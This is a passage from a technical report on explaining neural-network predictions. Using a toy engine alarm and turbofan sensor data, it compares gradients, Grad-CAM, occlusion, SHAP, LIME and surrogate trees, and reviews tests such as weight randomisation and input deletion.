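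The user has to choose a layer. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) explains that the last convolutional layer is the usual choice because it should offer the best compromise between meaning and location. In the alarm, if a layer held the two readings as two positions in a map, both positions would score 0 because both gradients are zero. The hidden layer has only one position, so a heat map made there could not separate the sensors.

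Using one coefficient for a whole map causes a more serious problem. Suppose a map has an activation of 1 at each of two positions, and the rest of the network uses only the first, with a weight of 1. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so Grad-CAM scores both positions 0.5.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (IJCAI 2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested whether this happens in a realistic network. They trained an image classifier with the weights from the bottom of its last convolutional maps fixed at zero, so the lowest 54 of an image's 224 rows of pixels could not affect the output. The correct label was still among the network's top five guesses for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for a version without this constraint.

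The researchers then made pictures with one object in the usable area and another of the same class in the blocked area. The blocked area accounted for about 22% of the strength of Grad-CAM's heat maps, measured by the square root of the summed squares of the scores. Its share was between 18.5% and 55.8% for six related methods. It was zero only for HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position.

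If a heat map highlights the lung on an X-ray, a doctor may be wrong to conclude that the network based its prediction on the lung, because the highlighted area may just contain something that activated the filters.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes an input and records how far the output falls. The network needs a number for every input, so the user has to choose a replacement. If both sensors read 1 and sensor 1 is replaced with 0, the alarm still sounds because sensor 2 is high. Replacing only sensor 2 also leaves the alarm on, so both sensors score 0.

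Replacing both readings at once stops the alarm and gives the pair a score of 1. The choice of which inputs to group also affects the result for images. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection from radar images, describes earlier work in which the highlighted area moved when researchers changed the size of the grey square covering part of the picture.

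The replacement value can change the scores just as much. Replacing either reading with −1 turns off the alarm, so each sensor would score 1. But neither sensor ever reads −1, so these scores only describe how the network handles an impossible input.

### Shapley values and absent inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Applied to a network, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes:

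φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every group S that excludes input i, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. If an absent sensor counts as reading 0, whichever of the alarm's two sensors is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor 0.5.

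Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a widely used version. They showed that, among methods whose scores add up to the prediction, only Shapley values have three properties:

- The scores account for the whole prediction, starting from a base value.
- An absent input scores zero.
- If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its score does not fall.

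This uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what "absent" means. Software can replace an absent reading with values from other recordings, ignoring the readings that are present, or it can use only values that are likely given those readings. Suppose the alarm now depends on sensor 1 alone, and the two sensors always agree and are high in 10% of recordings. When both are high, the first option gives scores of 0.9 and 0. The second gives 0.45 and 0.45, because a high reading on sensor 2 implies one on sensor 1. Chen and colleagues call the first option true to the model and the second true to the data. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second option but often simplify the computation by assuming that the inputs are independent, which leads to the first. Two engineers who both report SHAP values can therefore be reporting different quantities.

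Shapley values also take a lot of computing. There are about 2.1 million groups if each of an engine's 21 sensors counts as one input, and the number of groups has 190 digits if the inputs are 630 individual readings. In practice, software evaluates a sample of the groups.

### Why the scores disagree

| Method | Choice made here | Scores | What each score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 0 and 0 | Effect of a tiny change in one reading |
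| Integrated Gradients | Baseline of (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | Share of the rise in output as both readings rise together |
| LRP | Basic rule, first network | 0 and 0 | Relevance passed back through the layers |
| Grad-CAM | Layer holding the readings | 0 and 0 | Activation times the average gradient |
| Occlusion | Replacement of 0 | 0 and 0 | Effect of removing one reading |
| Shapley values | Absent means 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Average effect of adding one reading |

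These scores are all correct. Occlusion shows that returning one sensor to normal would not silence the alarm, and Shapley values divide the credit for an alarm that would not have sounded if both sensors had read normal. But a mechanic who saw Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 might expect fixing one cause to halve the output. Shapley values would also be 0.5 and 0.5 for an alarm that sounds only when both sensors are high, while occlusion would give 1 and 1.

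Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. Shapley values split the credit equally because the output stays at zero unless both inputs are above zero. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

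The methods give different results because they measure different things. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two explanations is correct without first specifying what the score should measure. They trace the differences to five choices: what counts as absent, the reference, the path, how inputs are perturbed, and the rule for passing credit back. *GRANITE* (2026) defines disagreement more narrowly, as a result of how methods mask inputs or divide the joint effects of several inputs, and looks for regions of the data where explanations agree.

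In practice, the differences can be large. Somani and Prasad's *Rethinking Explainer Trust* compared heat maps from Grad-CAM with ones from LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. On a standard set of photographs, the two often overlapped by less than 0.4, where 1 would mean identical areas. The paper treats agreement between methods as a sign of stability. But agreement is weak evidence that an explanation answers the user's question, since four of the six methods in the table agree on 0 and 0.

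Attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared such models on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three highest-scoring features was different, and 8.0% of pairs had none in common. An audit for sex discrimination could flag one model and pass another that had reached the same decision.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, if two networks each rely on a different one of the two thermometers described earlier, a faithful ranking will change from one network to the other. An engineer can avoid this by leaving the two thermometers unranked.

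### A theorem about what scores can reveal

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed. In a study of clinical trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such inferences can be no better than guessing.

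The theorem covers attributions that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Complete scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

The theorem also assumes a rich class of models, roughly one that can represent functions made of straight pieces, as moderately large ReLU networks can. Finally, the baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Under these conditions, for any two ways the output might respond to a reading, such as rising or falling, no test based on the scores alone is guaranteed to tell them apart better than chance.

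A single input shows why. Suppose the reading is 2, the baseline is 0, and the output is 1 at the reading and 0 at the baseline. Completeness then requires a score of 1, whatever the function does elsewhere. All three of these networks fit:

- The output is x/2, so raising the reading slightly raises the output.
- The output is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the saturated unit, so a slight change has no effect.
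- The output climbs to 2 at a reading of 1 and then falls steadily, so raising the reading slightly lowers the output.

The reverse also holds, because changing the network's output at the baseline changes the score but not the network's behavior near the reading. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. In theory, gradients are reliable for sufficiently small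 changes, and all these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model.

The paper also has a constructive result, which is that a user with a well-defined question can answer it by querying the network directly. To find out whether the output depends on a reading, the user varies the reading at random within a chosen range, δ, and checks whether the output ever moves by more than a threshold, ε. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, then n queries detect a dependence with a probability of at least

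1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The test never reports a dependence that does not exist. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, five queries detect a dependence on one feature about 92% of the time. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 queries to reach a detection rate above 90%, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features.

An engineer could therefore check one named sensor with little computation, but could not check every combination of 630 readings. The engineer would also need a bound on how fast the output can change, and realistic variations to test, because one temperature in a real engine seldom changes while everything else stays constant.

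### Credit for suppressor variables

Most attribution methods also credit suppressors, such as the air sensor that corrected the exhaust reading for the weather. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for the scores in a two-input problem of the same form. Gradients, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion-style measures all gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

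For an engine with an exhaust reading of 0.5 and an air reading of 0.8, the earlier weights of 0.70 and −0.71 give SHAP scores of about 0.35 and −0.57 if the inputs are treated as independent. The air sensor's score is larger in magnitude. Integrated Gradients gives the same result with the average readings as its baseline. The conditional version of SHAP also gives the air sensor a score, which depends partly on the exhaust reading.

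A few methods gave the suppressor exactly zero importance, including the activation pattern and a version of Shapley values that divides up the model's overall fit to the target. All of them use the correlations in the data as well as the model. The derivations cover only a linear problem. Wilming and colleagues also define an important input as one statistically associated with the target, a definition that suits questions about the data better than questions about the model.

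### The case for attribution

Lobet and Chiaromonte object more fundamentally that a network need not contain any attributions for a method to recover, so scores computed afterwards may be mere rationalisations. Defenders of these methods can reply that the scores measure the network's input-output behaviour, and can do so accurately even if the network never computed them. Sarpong and Commey accept that no method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them along with the scores.

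The scores can be useful when the reference is clear. The toy engine network at the start of the report predicts a life of 54 cycles for an engine with a temperature of 1.0 and a pressure of −1.0, and 106 cycles for an engine with the usual readings. Integrated Gradients attributes −32 cycles to the temperature and −20 to the pressure, which accounts for the whole difference of 52. An engineer can check both figures against the network.

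Attribution has also exposed faults in classifiers. Besides the side markers on chest X-rays, Somani and Prasad cite medical classifiers whose heat maps focused on ruler marks, patches and bubbles introduced during imaging. In their own experiments, maps for a bird classifier sometimes highlighted a perch or foliage instead of the bird. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers that relied on watermarks.

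Attribution is more dependable in these cases because the heat map only has to suggest where to look. A person can then recognise a ruler, for example, as irrelevant, cover it up and see whether the prediction changes. A map that highlights only the diseased tissue is much less reassuring, since Grad-CAM can highlight areas that the network doesn't use. Shortcuts are also harder to recognise in sensor readings. A high score for engine age would be an obvious warning, but a shortcut based on an unusual combination of temperatures and pressures could look like ordinary wear.

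## Approximating the network with a simpler model

A surrogate is a simpler model, fitted to a network's outputs, that people interpret instead of the network. Unlike a list of attribution scores, a surrogate makes predictions, so anyone who can run the network can check how often those predictions match the network's. A surrogate can imitate the network near one input (a local surrogate) or over all inputs (a global surrogate).

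### How LIME explains one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known local method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It needs no access to weights or activations. To explain one alarm, the software goes through five steps:

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as sensors, words or patches of an image.
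2. Create thousands of altered copies by changing some of these parts at random.
3. Run the network on every copy and record its output.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²). Here D is the distance between copy z and the original, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood.
5. Fit a linear model g that uses only a few of the parts, by minimising Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the network's output for copy z.

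The coefficients of g are the explanation. For instance, a positive coefficient on exhaust temperature means a higher reading tends to raise the network's output for engines like this one.

In an early demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

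LIME also has some theoretical support. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient when the model is linear. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that features the model never uses get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Both papers also found that an unlucky choice of settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

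### Neighbourhood width and random sampling

The most important setting is the width. In the toy engine network described earlier, a hidden unit is inactive for the engine with a temperature of −0.5 and a pressure of 0.6, so small changes in the engine's readings do not affect the predicted 110 cycles. Larger changes can activate the unit, after which each further increase of 1 in temperature lowers the prediction by 32 cycles.

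Suppose the weighted samples form a bell curve around this engine's readings, with the same standard deviation for both sensors. With enough samples, temperature's coefficient in the best linear fit is −32 times the share of samples in which the hidden unit is on.

| Standard deviation of the samples | Share with the unit on | Temperature coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1% | −0.02 |
| 1 | 26% | −8.4 |
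| 3 | 42% | −13.3 |

Each coefficient is correct in its own neighbourhood, but an engineer who saw only the first would conclude that temperature is irrelevant, and one who saw only the last would conclude that cooling the engine slightly would extend its predicted life.

*s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) reports the same problem in a model that classified wines. LIME's software for tabular data used a σ of 0.75, with no stated reason. Raising σ to 100 changed the order of the features. Lowering it to 0.1 made every coefficient zero, because a sample at a distance of 1 then has a weight of e^(−100), which leaves almost nothing to fit.

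LIME draws its samples at random, so even with a fixed width, two runs on the same alarm can give different explanations. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026), in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*, measured this on models that predict an outcome from a log of events, such as the steps in a patient's treatment. They took ten cases from each of 22 datasets and ran LIME ten times per case with different random seeds. For a neural network, the average similarity between runs ranged from 0.28 to 0.96 across the datasets. It was 0.54, 0.63 and 0.96 for the three datasets on sepsis patients.

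LIME was usually less stable on longer logs. Its lowest stability score came from a dataset whose cases averaged 152 events, which gives LIME many more inputs to vary. Stability also depended on the type of model. On one dataset, LIME scored 0.36 for the neural network and 0.93 for a model made of many decision trees. Yaacov and colleagues were testing their own rival method, but these figures are for LIME alone.

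LIME explanations are stable for some networks. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (2026) reports very consistent explanations over ten repetitions for a model that detects faults in energy systems. Operators therefore have to measure stability on their own network. Fixing the random seed would make every run identical but only hide the variation. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) instead reports running LIME 20 times for each patient case. Repetition averages out the sampling noise, though it cannot correct a badly chosen kernel width.

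A very high stability score can also indicate a poor approximation. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) points out that near-perfect stability often comes from a surrogate too inflexible to match the model it approximates.

### Queries on inputs that never occur

LIME often changes each reading independently, although real readings move together. It might turn the readings from a hot, heavily loaded engine into a copy with a high exhaust temperature and almost no fuel flow. The network still returns a number for this unrealistic copy, and LIME uses that number to fit the surrogate.

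*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how often random sampling produces unusual combinations of input values. For two almost perfectly correlated measurements from a breast cancer dataset, independent sampling produced such combinations 66% of the time. Sampling that preserved the correlation reduced this to 12%. For a weakly correlated pair, the rate was about 7% with either method.

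Sampling that preserves correlations can still produce impossible values. In US census records, both kinds of sampling gave about 73% of the artificial people an impossible value, mostly a negative capital gain or capital loss. Most real people have zero for both, so adding symmetrical noise makes each value negative half the time and at least one of them negative in 75% of copies. The same problem would arise with a flow meter on an idle pump, which reads zero. LIME's own sampler, tested on a different set of census features, produced values outside physical limits in only 0.2% of copies. However, a separate detector flagged 36% of its copies as unusual, compared with 10% of real records.

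LIME's explanation can change if it queries the model with impossible inputs. Network traffic data obey strict rules. For example, an average packet size cannot exceed the maximum, and certain flags exist only in one protocol. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) compared standard LIME with a version that repairs each altered copy of an input to obey such rules. They used three types of attack-detection model and four datasets.

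In six of the 12 combinations, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run. With the rule-abiding version, the average overlap between runs in those six fell from 1 (identical) to 0.575. The apparent reliability of the standard explanations therefore depended on how LIME built its neighbourhood. El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed the sampling and added the repairs at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

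A method that queries only valid inputs provably gives the same explanation for any two models that respond identically to every valid input. A method that also queries invalid inputs can explain those models differently, even though they behave identically on all real traffic. Model owners can also deliberately cause surrogates to misrepresent how a model works.

Unusual inputs are sometimes worth testing. A sensor stuck at one value produces combinations of readings that a healthy engine never would, and an engineer may want to know how the network would respond to them. Burger advises choosing inputs to suit the question and stating which ones the explanation covers.

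### Trees and rules for the whole network

To build a global surrogate, an engineer runs the network on many recordings and trains a simpler model to reproduce the network's predictions rather than the engines' actual outcomes. A common choice is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Each path through the tree can be written as a rule, such as "if exhaust temperature is above 1.2 and fuel flow is above 0.8, raise the alarm". Researchers call this rule extraction. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, extracts decision trees from neural networks.

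Success is usually measured by fidelity. *CORTEX* (2025), a method for extracting rules, defines fidelity as the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same prediction. A larger tree can match the network more closely but is harder to read. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes a third quantity in this trade-off, coverage, which is how much of the input space the surrogate describes. LIME covers less of the input space so that a simple model can fit well.

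Adding branches also leaves fewer recordings to learn from in each one. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) addresses this by estimating the input distribution, generating new inputs from it and labeling them with the network. The extracted trees matched the original models better than conventionally trained trees did. For rare faults, though, the generated inputs will be unrealistic if the estimated distribution is inaccurate.

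Exact copies are possible for some models. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 that a model made of many decision trees can be converted into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. They also showed that checking whether a given tree is equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Even the smallest exact tree may be too large to read.

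A model that only approximates a network may lose what made the network worth using. In an experiment on medical insurance costs, *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate that closely matched a neural network, with an agreement score of 0.92. The surrogate still predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did, apparently because the small part of the network's behaviour that it missed mattered a good deal.

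### A surrogate that never raises the alarm

High fidelity is especially easy to achieve when alarms are rare. If a network raises an alarm on 100 of 10,000 recordings, a surrogate that never raises an alarm agrees with it 99% of the time but explains none of the alarms. A small decision tree that reproduces 80 of the 100 alarms and adds 90 of its own agrees slightly less often, 98.9% of the time. If half of the 100 recordings closest to the network's alarm threshold set off its alarm, the surrogate that never raises an alarm gets 50 of these 100 wrong. The tree in this example gets 45 wrong.

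| Measure | Never raises an alarm | Small tree |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all recordings | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Network's alarms that the surrogate reproduces | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Surrogate's alarms that the network also raises | No alarms | 80 of 170 |
| Agreement on the 100 recordings nearest the threshold | 50% | 55% |

The useless surrogate scores slightly higher on overall agreement, but its agreement on alarms is poor. The last row shows that the tree imitates the network well on clear alarms but does little better than a coin toss on borderline cases.

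*DeforestVis* (2023) warns that overall accuracy may be a poor measure of fidelity when one outcome is rare or some errors cost more than others. Burger proposes comparing a surrogate with a trivial one:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's disagreement with the network) / (trivial predictor's disagreement with the network)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no improvement on the trivial predictor. If the trivial predictor is "no alarm", the first surrogate correctly scores 0. But the tree scores 1 − 1.1%/1.0% = −0.1, because the formula gives missed and false alarms equal weight. The skill score therefore cannot replace separate counts of the two.

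A local surrogate can also be accurate on average but inaccurate near the input it is meant to explain. Burger trained a small neural network on a two-dimensional problem, chose 50 points near its decision boundary and fitted a local surrogate around each. The average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 close to the point being explained. Only 4% of the samples were that close, so they barely affected the overall average. The surrogates' skill relative to a constant prediction was 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the point.

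Developers can instead report fidelity for smaller groups. *ReasonX* (2026) gives a separate figure for each leaf of a surrogate tree, an endpoint where the tree makes a prediction. In the example, the leaves that raise an alarm would average 80 out of 170, or 47%, so a mechanic who read the rule for one of those leaves would know not to rely on it much. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared groups of people and found that a global surrogate's fidelity for one group could differ from its overall average by up to 13.5%. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. An airline could make the same comparison between routes or engine types.

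### Must a surrogate be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the network perfectly could replace it, and any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with the network 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that users who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, or the network itself. She recommends using a readable model from the start.

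Users can check whether the surrogate agrees with the network on a particular alarm by running both models and comparing the outputs. Rudin's other objection is harder to answer, because even when the outputs match, the surrogate can reach them from different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS's scores might depend on race only through those factors. A surrogate could also omit an input that the network uses. If a network relies on engine age but the engineer gives the surrogate only temperatures and pressures, the surrogate will attribute every alarm to those readings.

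Rudin's first argument is strongest against a surrogate meant to describe the whole network. A surrogate meant for only some inputs can match the network exactly on those inputs. For example, whenever the hidden unit in the toy engine network is on, the network's prediction equals 106 − 32 × temperature + 20 × pressure. This formula is wrong when the unit is off, so it could not replace the network. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise aimed for faithfulness only near one input.

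Several philosophers go further and defend explanations that are not exactly true anywhere, often using the earlier comparison with idealised scientific models. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that the aim should be understanding, which an approximate model can provide. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) observes that doctors already rely on colleagues whose stated reasons do not match how they reached a judgment.

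The comparison with science has a limit. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) accepts that approximate models help experts make predictions within a restricted range, but warns that they can mislead lay users who take them for an account of how the system works. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* replies to Rudin that readable models also only approximate the world. But if a readable model is wrong about the world, its predictions fail and someone may notice. A surrogate can misrepresent the network without affecting the network's predictions, so nothing draws attention to the error.

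Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and they have clear uses as summaries. New operators could use the small tree to learn what usually sets off the alarm, provided they also learn that the tree misses one alarm in five. An engineer could use a local surrogate that has passed a check near the threshold to estimate how far a temperature must fall before the alarm stops. Neither surrogate could prove that the network ignores engine age.

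## Testing an explanation before relying on it

An attribution map or a surrogate can look sensible even when it does not match the network, so engineers need tests that an unfaithful explanation can fail. The table lists six such tests.

| What to do | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the network's weights with random numbers | The explanation changes about as much as it would between two different engines | It stays nearly the same |
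| Delete the top-ranked inputs, then restore only those | The output moves much further than after random deletions, and restoring the inputs brings it back | It moves no further than after random deletions |
| Add realistic sensor noise | The ranking holds as long as the prediction does | The ranking changes although the prediction does not |
| Retrain from another random start | The same inputs rank highest | Different inputs rank highest |
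| Train a network on a planted shortcut | The shortcut ranks high for this network but not for a clean one | It ranks low for this network, or high for both |
| Train on data in which only certain inputs can matter | Those inputs get nearly all the credit | Other inputs get credit |

Some published tests are much easier to pass. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) reports nearly perfect fidelity for explanations of its fault-detection network. For SHAP, it defines fidelity as how closely the SHAP scores add up to the network's output. In the toy engine example, an explanation could get perfect fidelity while attributing the whole difference of −52 cycles from the usual prediction to a sensor the network never reads.

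### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the best-known of these tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back toward the input, and recomputed the heat maps at each step. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The guided backpropagation maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a trained network.

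In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were over 95% accurate on the training images but no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost at once. This can happen even in a linear network, where Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the reading's distance from its baseline. Suppose an engine's exhaust temperature is 3 above the baseline and its fuel flow 0.2 above. Trained weights of −10 and −8 give scores of −30 and −1.6, while random weights of 6 and −9 give 18 and −1.8. Exhaust temperature ranks first by size both times because its reading is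 unusual. The change in the network is visible only in the sign, so engineers should compare signed scores.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that the test can reward bad explanations. A map of random dots would get an excellent score because it would change completely. The test can also penalise good explanations, because the lower layers keep responding to the same parts of the image after the upper layers are randomised. When the researchers randomised one layer of the ResNet-34 network, the network's outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals because some connections bypass that layer, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar.

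Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test but were better than gradients and Integrated Gradients at finding the image regions that changed the prediction when blurred. They conclude that the test can establish whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed on purpose-built images that contained several objects.

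The test also needs a threshold for how much the maps must change. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) set it by measuring how similar a method's maps were for 50 random pairs of chest X-rays. A method passed if its maps from before and after randomising the whole network were less similar than the maps for those pairs. Guided backpropagation passed, while XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, failed.

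Researchers still find failures in 2026, and whether a method passes can depend on how they measure similarity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier. For one method, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00, but SSIM, a measure of visual similarity, fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a network's built-in map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation, although the top 10% of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the level expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of the problems that Binder and colleagues found. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes a version of the test that needs no similarity measure.

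*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* reports a more worrying failure. Randomising the last block of a network changed the predicted disease class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from one method still had a correlation above 0.93 with the originals, so a reader could not have told from them that the prediction had changed.

### Deleting inputs from the engine network

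Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of map on 40 of the simulated FD001 engines. Two of them, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, explained the predictions of an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The third, attention, came from a Transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers. For each map, the researchers ranked the readings by the absolute size of their scores, set the top 20% to zero and recorded how far the predicted life moved. They then started from a window of zeros and restored only the top 20%.

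| Measure | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement after deleting the top 20% (cycles) | 35.8 | 35.3 | 12.6 |
| Distance from the original prediction with only the top 20% restored (cycles) | 11.7 | 10.7 | 39.1 |
| Rank correlation after adding noise | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Rank correlation between two training runs | 0.63 | 0.56 | Not tested |

The LSTM's typical error is about 15.5 cycles, so a change of 35 cycles is large. Integrated Gradients and occlusion clearly find readings that affect the output. Nguyen and colleagues recommend either method for maintenance reports and would use attention only to show which cycles the network attends to.

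They do not report what happens after deleting a random 20%, but their figures allow a rough estimate. In a linear network, the first two rows of the table would add up to the total difference between an engine's prediction and the prediction for a window of zeros. This total is 47.5 cycles for Integrated Gradients and 51.7 for attention, so a random 20% would account for about 9.5 and 10.3 cycles respectively. By this estimate, Integrated Gradients does nearly four times as well as chance, and attention does barely better than chance. The networks are not linear and the averages ignore whether predictions rose or fell, so the random deletions should still be run, which would take little extra work.

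The comparison with attention has two further weaknesses. Some of the gap may come from the Transformer itself, because nobody tested the other methods on it. Nguyen and colleagues also gave every sensor in a cycle the same attention score, so the top 20% consists of six whole cycles out of 30, while the other methods could choose individual readings. A fairer test would apply all three methods to the Transformer and add up the scores for each cycle.

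Replacing deleted readings with zero is also questionable. After rescaling, zero is a sensor's average in the training data, so deleting scattered readings might make a worn engine's exhaust temperature appear to drop to the fleet average for one cycle and then jump back. No real engine behaves like this, so part of the 35 cycles may be the network's reaction to a strange input. Using zero also favours Integrated Gradients and occlusion, since both already measure importance by comparison with zero.

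Jutte and Odyurt (2026), in *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a network that monitored the electric current of a small computer to detect a faulty fan or a low voltage. To compute SHAP scores, they split the current into components, such as its level and its rapid fluctuations. They replaced the absent components with samples from training recordings instead of zeros, because a real signal always has some rapid fluctuation. Engineers could run the deletion test once with zeros and once with readings from other engines to see whether the result holds.

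An input can be relevant even if removing it barely changes the output. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* that a network can switch to another internal route when part of its input disappears, leaving the output unchanged. A simple example is the alarm described earlier, which either of two sensors can set off.

The ranking of methods can also differ between datasets. On two harder subsets, where engines fly under six operating conditions, deleting occlusion's top-ranked readings moved the prediction by 61 and 52 cycles, compared with 42 and 35 for Integrated Gradients. These results come from 20 engines and one network per subset.

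### Adding noise and retraining

For the noise test, Nguyen and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the rescaled readings, which is 5% of each sensor's normal spread. The rankings hardly changed for any method. Attention scored as well as the other two methods despite doing so badly on the deletion test, so a stable map can still be a poor guide to what changes the prediction. The noise level was conventional, and an operator should instead base it on the sensors' specifications. The operator should also test a slow drift or a stuck sensor, because independent random errors do not simulate these faults.

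Retraining changed the maps much more than noise did. The researchers trained a second LSTM from another random start and compared its maps with the first network's on the same 40 engines. The correlations were 0.63 and 0.56. Squared, they show that one network's ranking accounts for about 40% and 31% of the variation in the other's. A mechanic could therefore end up checking different sensors depending on which of two equally valid training runs produced the map. Because the maps are so stable under noise, the more likely cause is that the two networks use different readings. If so, each map may be right about its own network without showing what is wrong with the engine.

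Even 0.63 may overstate the agreement. Both networks read the same recordings, and the researchers ranked absolute scores, so an unusual reading could rank first in both for the same reason as in the exhaust example. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare the trained network's maps with those of a randomised one, which would show how much agreement the recordings produce by themselves. If that comparison gave a correlation of 0.5, for example, occlusion's 0.56 would show very little agreement beyond what the recordings produce.

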